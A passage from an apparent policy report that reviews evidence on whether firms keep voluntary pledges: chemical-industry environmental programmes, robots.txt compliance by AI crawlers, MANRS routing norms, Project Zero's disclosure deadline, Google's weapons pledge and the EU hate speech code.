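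Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each member with non-members of similar size, industry and location. They can match firms only on characteristics they can observe, so a difference in managers' attitudes may remain hidden. They can also compare changes in emissions instead of levels. If members' emissions fall by 30% and non-members' fall by 20% over the same period, researchers credit the programme with the extra ten percentage points. This method removes the effect of any difference that stays constant, such as older equipment, but it assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the programme.

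A more ambitious method uses an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose that local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up its plant there, so that joining a programme now costs the company less. Dow joins, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Researchers can then use that plant to study the effect of membership. The reasoning fails if Dow also installs the cleaner equipment in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems and found no sign of them, though they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

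### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

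The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which specified more than 100 management practices for firms to set up but no results for them to achieve. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but named no amount, so a firm could have satisfied it with a trivial reduction, such as using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Antitrust law limited the association's power to punish members, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

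King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could work without penalties. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these owned about a third of the factories.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory would emit in a given year, based on its size and branch of the industry. Each factory's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a firm's score was the average across its factories.

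Large firms, well-known firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms that polluted more than competitors in their sector were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox had predicted that the heavier polluters would join more often, because they have the most to gain from sharing a reputation with cleaner companies.

After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could easily have arisen by chance. This stricter test had little data to draw on, because few firms joined or left the programme during those years. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed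 it up.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period, so the association could truthfully have reported a large fall in pollution under Responsible Care. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have influenced non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to firms that had not joined. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more fully from the start. Members would then have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were, and would have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

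Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to resolve the question by using instrumental variables and a longer period. Their working paper covers 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001 and measures toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, which they call pollution intensity. They distrusted one of the figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate output, because factories reported it inconsistently. A factory whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

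In an ordinary regression, members' pollution intensity was more than 20% higher than that of other factories with similar measured characteristics. When the researchers used instruments to allow for selection, the difference shrank to 3–5% and was no longer statistically significant. So most of the apparent harm came from the kind of firm that joined. This is the bias Keating described, and here it made the programme look worse than it was.

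For the full sample, the plausible effect of membership ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution intensity to a 12% increase, so the main results show no clear difference either way. In a few versions of their analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect differ between periods and found that members' pollution intensity was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable factories, though these estimates passed only a lenient test of significance. An increase of that size would cancel at least a year of progress, since pollution intensity across all factories was falling by about 6% a year. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce pollution, and may have increased it.

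Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention two possible reasons why a promise to pollute less could lead a firm to pollute more, though they did not design their study to explain this. Regulators may watch members less closely, or firms may treat joining as a substitute for effort. The researchers also found signs that membership helped some of the dirtiest factories, possibly because the programme spread better methods, but they found clear reductions in pollution intensity at only about 1% of member factories.

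### Fewer accidents, but no help from auditors

The industry had created the programme after an accident, and pollution was only one of its concerns. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 factories over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 factories, a reduction of 69%. When they matched similar factories instead, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 factories. The estimates differ more than fourfold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both suggest a real benefit. Even the smaller one implies that the programme averted losses of $180 million a year.

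This is the best evidence that Responsible Care changed conduct, and it comes from the same two researchers who found no benefit for pollution. One explanation is that an explosion makes the news and damages every company in the industry, whereas few people notice a factory's routine emissions. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. Members therefore had a strong shared interest in preventing accidents. King and Lenox point out that with pollution, a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's public image without solving the problem.

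The industry did respond to criticism. In 2002 the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. King became more optimistic, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. But the research behind that opinion appeared in 2005, too early to show the effects of compulsory certification.

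Two later studies compared members and non-members before and after the change. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible average effect on emissions. The accident result is consistent with the earlier, favourable one, because it means only that certification added nothing measurable to whatever the programme was already doing.

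The most likely reason is that a factory could pass its audit without reducing its emissions. Harrison describes the Canadian version of Responsible Care, in which independent auditors checked whether a facility had every element of the required management system but did not assess its environmental performance.

### The case for 33/50 and ISO 14001

Supporters of voluntary programmes have a better example in 33/50, in which the EPA challenged companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. A firm could join by writing to the agency to pledge a reduction of any size. Only 13% of the firms the EPA contacted joined, yet total releases reached the 50% goal a year early and were 55% below the 1988 level by 1995. The EPA and many others cited this as a success for the voluntary approach.

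Harrison recalculated the reduction step by step, removing the parts that the programme could not have caused or probably did not cause.

| What the calculation counts | Reduction as a share of 1988 releases | Reduction as a share of 1990 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 1995 | 55% | n/a |
| Only reductions after the programme began | 40% | 47% |
| Only reductions by participants | 27% | 32% |
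| Only what participants did beyond the rate of non-participants | 9% | 11% |

The last row comes from a simple comparison of participants, which cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, with non-participants, which cut theirs by 36%. The extra 19 percentage points amount to 11% of all 1990 releases, because participants accounted for only part of the total.

Even 11% is probably too high. Firms that already planned large cuts had good reason to join, since they would receive a certificate for those cuts. International law also required firms to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer, and these two account for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995. However, some non-participants may have made cuts because they took the programme as a hint that regulation was coming, in which case the calculation understates the programme's effect.

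More elaborate studies disagree. Coglianese and Nash report that Khanna and Damon credited participation with cutting toxic releases by about 28% over the first three years. Innes and Sam also found a reduction, mostly in 1991 and 1992. But Vidovic and Khanna concluded that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme started, and Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once the analysis left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. The programme may well have brought some cuts forward, but the evidence cannot support the 55% figure it is known for.

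ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. A facility that adopts it must identify its effects on the environment, set goals for reducing them, check its progress and correct any shortfall. To be certified, it must also have a registered outside body confirm that its system meets the standard. Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities spent less time in breach of environmental law and released somewhat less toxic pollution. Coglianese and Nash call this investigation one of the most sophisticated.

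These benefits were small. Certified facilities spent an average of one week less out of compliance than others, and Potoski and Prakash described the reduction in toxic releases as "not a very large improvement". A study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec found that certified facilities did worse than the rest. ISO 14001 requires auditors to inspect a management system, as the later version of Responsible Care does, and lets each facility set its own goals. An orderly firm could meet the standard while aiming low, so it is mildly encouraging that certification makes any difference at all.

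### What the programmes have in common

Darnall and Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007, covering more than 30,000 firms and including research on 33/50, ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. According to *Study*, an EPOnline news report on their work, firms that had not joined a programme performed 7.7% better than those that had. Where participants monitored themselves, the gap was 24%. Darnall blamed weak goals and a lack of outside oversight, which lets firms take credit for joining without keeping to the goals.

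Pooling studies averages out the peculiarities of individual programmes, but not a bias that the studies share. If dirtier firms tend to join, as they did in the chemical industry, some of the 7.7% reflects differences between the firms rather than the effect of joining. The 24% figure is also hard to attribute to monitoring, because programmes that use outside monitors may differ from the others in many ways, such as having stricter goals or more willing members. The chemical industry provides a cleaner test because the same programme first lacked outside certification and then required it. The change made no measurable difference. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against expecting much from self-monitored pledges, but weak evidence that adding an auditor would make them more effective.

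Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to carry out their promises to regulate themselves. This weakens the case for using pledges to reform bad performers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's existing willingness to do the right thing, but cannot replace inspections and penalties.

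Coglianese and Nash reach a similar conclusion from a much wider range of programmes. A programme's total effect depends on how many firms join and how much each one changes, and both tend to be low. Governments usually set strict entry conditions for the programmes with the most attractive rewards, so few firms apply. Programmes that are easy to enter attract more firms but require less of them. Even where researchers found an effect, it could fade. Participants in the EPA's Climate Wise programme, for example, changed their behaviour for at most a year or two.

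Programmes usually worked best when firms faced the prospect of a law. Before it launched 33/50, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act. Firms also made larger cuts in states where environmental groups had many members, perhaps because managers there thought new rules more likely. Chile negotiated agreements with several industries to bring firms into line with existing law. Researchers attribute the agreements' success partly to the country's fairly strong environmental regulation and partly to their clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties. Mexico tried a voluntary programme for its leather tanneries because its regulators were too weak to impose mandatory rules, and that weakness also undermined the programme.

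The threat of regulation makes it harder to isolate the effect of the promise. If a company signs 33/50 and cuts its emissions because it expects a law, the expected law may explain the whole reduction. The promise could still have led the company to act sooner or more cheaply. Harrison adds that when a government uses a programme to avoid regulating, the programme's results should be compared with what regulation would have achieved, not with what firms would have done if left alone.

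Not every government can credibly threaten to regulate. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S*, describe American agencies as lacking the credibility to threaten new rules because Congress limits their role in law-making. Officials sometimes turned to voluntary programmes because there was too little political will for a law, most obviously on climate change, and firms could see this too.

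### When nobody has to report the result

The studies of toxic chemicals were possible because factories had to keep reporting, whereas firms can stop reporting on their climate targets. In Jiang, Kim and Lu's study of emissions targets that ended in 2020, nearly a third of the firms never disclosed an outcome. Among the firms that did, 88% met their targets. The success rate drops to 61% if the firms that disclosed no outcome are counted as failures.

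Neither percentage measures the effect of announcing a target, because some of the successful firms might have reached theirs anyway. The year was also unusual for testing a climate promise, since the pandemic reduced travel and production in many industries. The study is more informative about accountability, since the press overlooked nearly all the known failures.

Selective reporting can distort official programmes too. The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies recorded their greenhouse gas reductions. According to Coglianese and Nash, researchers found that participants reported reductions while their total emissions increased. A company could do this truthfully by listing only the projects that had cut emissions.

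### From factories to technology firms

Researchers will struggle to repeat these studies for technology companies, particularly AI developers. The work on Responsible Care compared thousands of factories, whereas the White House accord of September 2026 has six signatories. When nearly every important firm signs on the same day, researchers have no similar non-signatories to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cited the same difficulty with pledges in other concentrated industries as a reason for studying chemicals.

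Technology also changes faster than researchers can study it. Compulsory certification under Responsible Care began in 2005, and the studies of its effect appeared in 2018 and 2019. An AI company may replace its best model several times in a year and revise its safety promises almost as often, so few of the original promises would still be in force by the time researchers had collected ten years of data.

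The hardest problem is measurement. A pound of arsenic is the same substance at every factory, and the law requires factories to report it, but there is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model or how carefully a company tested it. King and Lenox noted that they had studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible". Outsiders can count some of the behaviour that technology firms make promises about, such as a crawler's visits to a website, and the methods used on factories may still work in those cases.

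The reasons the environmental programmes disappointed apply more widely than the methods. A technology company, like a chemical company, can join a pledge to share in its good reputation, choose its own goals and pass an audit of its procedures without changing its products. It can also claim credit for something it had already decided to do. The accident findings suggest that a pledge has a better chance of working where one company's failure would be obvious to the public and would harm its competitors.

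Having few firms might even help. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher, Rees, judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute's few members could watch one another closely. It could also turn to the government's nuclear regulator, and twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown. There are also few leading AI developers, but regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear companies, so a member that took extra care had less reason to fear losing customers to one that did not.

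## Do firms follow commitments that began in communities?

Trade associations and governments designed most of the environmental programmes, and the firms that joined often chose their own goals. Some norms that technology companies follow began among webmasters, network engineers, security researchers or the companies' own staff. These people knew the work and had their own reasons to want the rules kept, but they had no legal power over the firms.

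### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

The robots.txt convention began in 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming Martijn Koster's website. Koster proposed the file, and other webmasters helped refine the idea. According to Illyes's *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, search engines adopted the convention, and it served as an unofficial standard for over 20 years.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the convention as a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022 (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*). Koster and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and state that these "are not a form of access authorization". A site can set rules for all crawlers or for specific ones by name, but a crawler can still download a disallowed page or give a false name.

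OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Apple have all publicly promised that their crawlers will respect robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested such promises on a busy website at their university. The site's original file closed only three minor areas, and every two weeks they replaced the file with a stricter one. The first replacement asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second closed all but one part of the site, and the third closed everything except robots.txt itself. At the university's request, they exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, from the last two restrictions. For each of the other crawlers, they calculated the share of requests that the file allowed.

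| Crawler | Promise to respect robots.txt? | Requests within the rules, partial ban | Requests within the rules, total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
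| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues published results for 28 crawlers, 18 of them from operators that had promised to respect the file. Under the total ban, 11 of the 18 kept at least 90% of their requests within the rules, while none of the other ten exceeded 38%. Crawlers whose operators had made the promise were therefore more likely to comply, but some still did not. Apple, Microsoft and the marketing company BrightEdge had all promised to respect the file, yet each had a crawler that almost completely ignored the total ban.

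Selection explains some of the gap. Half of the ten crawlers without a known promise are general-purpose programming tools that anyone can run, so no single company is responsible for what they do. That leaves very few company crawlers to compare with those that have a known promise.

The experiment shows that the file changed what some crawlers did. When the researchers used it to close the site, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot stopped collecting pages, so their operators must have programmed them to respond. But the experiment cannot show that they did so because of a public promise, since a company might have built a crawler that followed the file anyway and then described it truthfully. PerplexityBot also shifted towards the permitted pages under the partial ban, even though its operator had made no promise.

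On average, crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, from 62% for the 30-second delay to 26% for the total ban. But many were already waiting 30 seconds when the delay rule was introduced, which means much of the compliance with it was not an effect of the rule. OpenAI's crawlers complied more with the total ban than with the partial one, possibly because they were using an old copy of the file. The standard recommends against relying on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers fetched a new one within a week.

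Crawlers posing as a company's own could also have made honest companies look bad. Kim and colleagues looked for crawlers that used a well-known name but came from an unexpected network, and found few. For example, only 33 of 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name looked suspicious. The university's security tools had probably blocked others before the researchers could count them.

These results come from one website in early 2025, and companies can reprogram a crawler in a day. More recent research has focused on what website owners ask crawlers to do. For instance, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examines which AI crawlers startups' websites allow, and distinguishes those that collect training data from those that serve AI search. It cannot show whether the crawlers obey the websites' rules.

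AI companies that obey robots.txt now have to forgo more content. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked GPTBot completely, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Some news organisations blocked every major AI crawler except the one whose owner had bought a licence. Robots.txt began as a way to protect overloaded servers, but it now helps publishers charge for their work, so a company that ignores it may be taking content its competitors pay for. Compliance may also be less than fully voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites legal research arguing that violations could have legal consequences.

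### Shared rules for internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. The system has no built-in way to check these announcements. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can divert traffic meant for those addresses. This usually harms an internet provider's customers rather than the provider, so providers have little incentive to pay for prevention.

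In 2014 a group of network operators started MANRS, the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security. Members promise to register their addresses in a recognised database and to block announcements from their customers that contradict it. Cloud and content companies must also promise to block packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood victims with traffic. Internet providers can choose whether to make this promise.

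*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) compares members' promises with public routing data from May 2022. Of the 849 member networks in the programme for internet providers, 95% met the registration requirement. More than 83% of all members fully met the filtering requirement, but that overstates how many were filtering, because most of the small networks carried no traffic for anyone else and so had nothing to filter. None of the 24 largest members complied fully, although the median one should have blocked only 2.5% of the customer announcements it passed on.

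Six months later, little had changed. APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023) reports that 25 of the 27 largest members still did not meet the filtering requirements. Operators told Du and colleagues that complicated business relationships and outdated equipment made compliance difficult.

Members registered their addresses more reliably than non-members of similar size. About 60% of small member networks had valid entries for all their addresses in the more secure type of database, compared with 25% of small non-members. For medium-sized networks the figures were 41% and 24%. Only the largest members were better than non-members at filtering out announcements that contradicted this database. At worst, 1.1% of the announcements they passed on were invalid, compared with 6.4% for large non-members. Small and medium-sized members passed on invalid announcements about as often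 as non-members did.

Du and colleagues did not test whether networks improved after joining, and there are signs that the results partly reflect which networks joined. Members' registration rate rose sharply after 2020, when MANRS opened a programme for cloud and content companies and large firms such as Amazon and Cloudflare joined. Membership also grew quickly in Brazil because the national internet registry campaigned for it. Organisations can enrol some of their networks and leave out others. Du and colleagues examined six organisations closely and found that five had networks outside MANRS that also met the registration standard. Those organisations may have had good habits before they signed, or the commitment may have influenced networks it did not formally cover.

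The evidence on forged addresses is less favourable. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Luckie and others that found no evidence that MANRS members were more likely than non-members to block forged addresses properly. In 2023, researchers traced packets with addresses that should never appear on the public internet and found 6,922 networks passing them on, including 359 MANRS members (*Martians Among Us*, 2025). MANRS had 931 member networks in late 2022, so perhaps a third of them passed on such packets. That would be a much higher rate than for the internet as a whole, but members tend to be larger and carry more of other people's traffic, so they have more chances to be detected.

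Anyone can look up whether a network has registered its addresses, but checking whether it blocks forged packets usually requires a volunteer inside the network or a misconfigured device that researchers can exploit. This suggests that members keep the promises others can check. But registration is also easier, and most members never had to promise to block forged addresses, so visibility may not be the main reason.

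A randomised trial suggests that exposure alone may not be enough to change what operators do. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, identified 2,320 operators that let forged packets out. They notified some privately, some through national computer security teams and some through engineers' public mailing lists, and did not notify a control group. Some networks in every group fixed the problem, but none of the notified groups did significantly better than the control group.

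In an earlier study without a control group, Luckie and others estimated that notices raised the repair rate by about 50%, and public notices appeared to work twice as well as private ones. The trial suggests that many of the operators who fixed the problem would have done so anyway. In a survey by Lone and colleagues, operators blamed a lack of time and technical expertise, which public embarrassment does not remedy.

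MANRS has since become more open about members' shortcomings. Until 2022 it reported them to members privately, and two of the operators Du and colleagues asked did not know these reports existed. In July 2023 Robachevsky, of the MANRS secretariat, told members that their scores would become public. MANRS now publicly rates internet providers as "Ready", "Aspiring" or "Lagging". Its steering committee can recommend suspending members that fall short (MANRS, 2022), but in a later survey MANRS was still asking whether to suspend members that do not improve or merely list them with a bad score. MANRS is also planning a more demanding tier with measurements and audits, according to SIDN Labs (2025).

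By late 2025 the MANRS initiative had 1,293 participants, and its organisers reported that routing incidents had fallen 53% in two years (Internet Society's *Recap*, 2025). The fall followed the decision to publish scores, but many networks outside MANRS were improving their security too. Without a comparison between members and non-members, we cannot attribute the fall to MANRS.

### A deadline for fixing software flaws

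When a researcher finds a security flaw in a company's software, telling the public at once helps attackers, while keeping quiet lets the company delay a repair. Many researchers so tell the company privately and set a date for publishing the flaw. The best-known deadline is Project Zero's, a team Google created in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own.

Project Zero has committed to publishing the flaws it reports, but the companies that make the software have promised nothing. Each report to a company includes a notice that the flaw is "subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the company releases a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. A company that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days,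 and the deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw (Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*).

Project Zero followed through on this early. In January 2015 it published, for the second time, a flaw in Microsoft's software before the company had fixed it, and less than two weeks later it did the same to Apple (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*).

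Companies usually met Project Zero's 90-day deadline. AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* quotes the team's count for its first four and a half years. Companies repaired 1,224 of 1,434 flaws within 90 days and another 174 in the extra two weeks, or 97.5% in total. Project Zero published the remaining 36 without a repair. For 2019 to 2021, Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, reported that companies had repaired 351 of 376 flaws, declined to repair 14 and not yet repaired 11, eight of which were past their deadline.

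Project Zero says companies now repair serious flaws much faster than they used to (Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*). It has an interest in saying so, and its figures don't include comparable flaws reported without a deadline. Schoen warns that the numbers depend on which products the team's researchers chose to examine. Still, in the first count, companies finished about 12% of the repairs during the extra two weeks that Project Zero grants only to companies that expect to finish in that time. This suggests at least some were working to the deadline.

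A company can meet the deadline without protecting its users. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has fixed a component but the companies that use it in their products have not yet passed the fix on. The rule changed the behaviour it measured, but part of the problem moved to a stage it did not cover.

### Google's staff and the weapons pledge

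In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles (EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). A section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, the pledge set the company apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

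Google's staff had brought about the pledge, but management wrote it and could change it. No outside body was responsible for checking which customers used Google's AI and for what. Outsiders could see that the Maven contract had ended, but it ended because of the protest, and the pledge may only have recorded a decision already made. It is much harder to establish whether the pledge led Google to turn down other military work over the next six years.

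On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its AI principles that covered weapons. Journalists confirmed the change by comparing the page with earlier screenshots (Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025), a standard that a weapon could meet. Google justified the change by saying that the technology had evolved rapidly and that democracies should lead in developing AI. Its blog post on responsible AI did not highlight the removal (Bicheno's *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, 2025).

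Google freed itself from its promise by openly rewriting it rather than breaking it, and accepted the embarrassment of doing so. Its main competitors had made no such pledge, so Google alone had been giving up whatever military work the principles excluded.

### Why some norms held better than others

The table compares the cases on three factors that might explain compliance. It divides MANRS by type of promise because members kept some promises much better than others.

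| Norm | Can others see a breach? | What can they do about it? | Cost to the firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | The site's owner can, if the crawler gives its real name | Block the crawler or complain publicly | Lost data | 11 of 18 promisers obeyed a total ban |
| MANRS, registering addresses | Anyone can | Publish a score, perhaps suspend the member | Low | 95% of internet providers complied |
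| MANRS, filtering by the largest networks | Mostly | Publish a score, perhaps suspend the member | High | Almost none complied fully, but few errors got through |
| MANRS, blocking forged addresses | Rarely | Publish a score, perhaps suspend the member | Moderate, with the benefit going to others | Members no better than non-members |
| 90-day deadline | Project Zero can | Publish the flaw | Engineers' time | Companies repaired 97.5% in time |
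| Google's weapons pledge | Only partly | Protest or resign | Military contracts | Google withdrew it |

Visibility seems to help, but it cannot fully explain why firms keep some commitments and not others. Apple's crawler identified itself and its visits appeared in the university's logs, yet it kept collecting pages from a closed site. Google's pledge was on a public web page, and Google still removed it. The trial by Lone and colleagues is the strongest evidence here, because the researchers chose at random which operators to notify, and telling an operator's peers made no measurable difference. In a village like Törbel, people who saw a breach could also penalize it, which engineers on a mailing list mostly cannot do.

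A community's power to punish fits the results better. Project Zero can do a company real harm by publishing an unrepaired flaw. It announces the date in advance and has carried out the threat against some of the world's largest firms. A website owner can try to block a crawler's network address, but the crawler's operator can switch to another. MANRS can remove a member from its list but cannot disconnect it from the internet. Project Zero is an unusual community enforcer, though, because Google pays its staff. A volunteer who published flaws in Microsoft's software would have less protection from retaliation. Publishing an unrepaired flaw also hurts the people who use the software.

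It is harder to judge how much money affects whether firms keep these commitments. Registering addresses costs little and nearly every member does it, while Google's promise, the most valuable, did not last. But the largest MANRS members fell short partly because their networks were complicated, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their crawlers out of a university website that was closed to them, even though both companies need data. That one site is worth little to either company, however, and in 2025 about nine in ten popular sites were still open to their crawlers. A better test would be whether they still stay out of closed sites once most of the sites they value have closed.

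The table's six rows are too few to distinguish between the three explanations, especially since promises that demand little of firms are often the easiest to check. No one measured how the firms behaved before and after making their promises. Project Zero's rule is the only community rule here with a strong record, and it worked on companies that had not made any promises.

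## What did firms do after pledges on online content, elections, security and climate?

Since 2016, large technology companies have signed joint pledges on hate speech, election deepfakes and software security, and Microsoft and Google have each set climate goals for 2030. Of these commitments, only the hate speech pledge had outsiders repeatedly measure what the companies did.

### The hate speech code and its yearly test

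In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed a three-page code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove whatever broke the law or their own rules. Eight more companies joined later, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025).

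For about six weeks in most years, anti-racism groups and similar organisations searched for posts that they judged illegal under national law. They reported each post as ordinary users and recorded what the company did. If the company did nothing, some groups reported the post again as "trusted flaggers", who have a separate reporting channel. In 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 reports. The table shows the share of reported content that each company removed, using figures from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

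| Results published | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% | n/a | n/a |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% | n/a | n/a |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% | n/a | n/a |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% | 70.6% | n/a |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% | 42.0% | n/a |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
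| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% | 58.4% | 60.2% |

Facebook's removal rate tripled in under four years, and more than half of that rise came in the first six months of testing. Across all companies, the rate then fell from 71% in 2020 to 62.5% in 2021 and barely recovered in 2022. The share of reports that companies reviewed within 24 hours fell further, from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. One group of testers suggested that pandemic disinformation had distracted the platforms, but reviews slowed further in 2022.

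Even in 2022, every company kept its promise on speed, because the code required each one only to review more than half of reports within a day. The code set no target for removals, and a target of 100% would be wrong because companies and testers sometimes disagree about what is illegal. That year Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received and YouTube disputed 3%.

The timing of the early rise suggests that the code or the testing made a difference. It is hard to be surer because the Commission's testers sent reports only to companies that had signed, which left no other platforms for comparison, and their first round came months after the signing. A German organisation had begun similar tests in the spring of 2016, but only in one country and under an earlier agreement with its government. The average also depends on which platforms receive the reports. In 2022, Twitter removed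 the least and received 30% of them.

### Tests the companies did not expect

Companies knew roughly when each official test would happen, because the Commission told them the broad period. They could also spot a test from an unusual pattern of reports. One participant told Michalon that in the departments concerned, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

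In the early summer of 2019, the testers reported 432 posts without warning the companies, who removed 70.6% of them. *The Outliers* (Berecz, 2019) notes that this was only 1.1 percentage points below the previous official result, although YouTube's rate had dropped by 17.6 points. This suggests that most companies had not been removing more posts just because they knew they were being tested.

A second surprise test, in January and February 2020, began about a month after an official round in which companies had removed 71% of the reported content. This time they removed 58% of 484 posts, according to the *Monitoring Report* (2020) of the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), to which many of the testers belong. The drop may partly reflect a different mix of content, because the two rounds covered different countries and the second included many homophobic posts from Croatia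 and Latvia prompted by local news stories. But the mix can hardly explain the change at Twitter, which replied to 82% of ordinary users' reports within 24 hours during the official round in November and to 1.57% in the surprise test.

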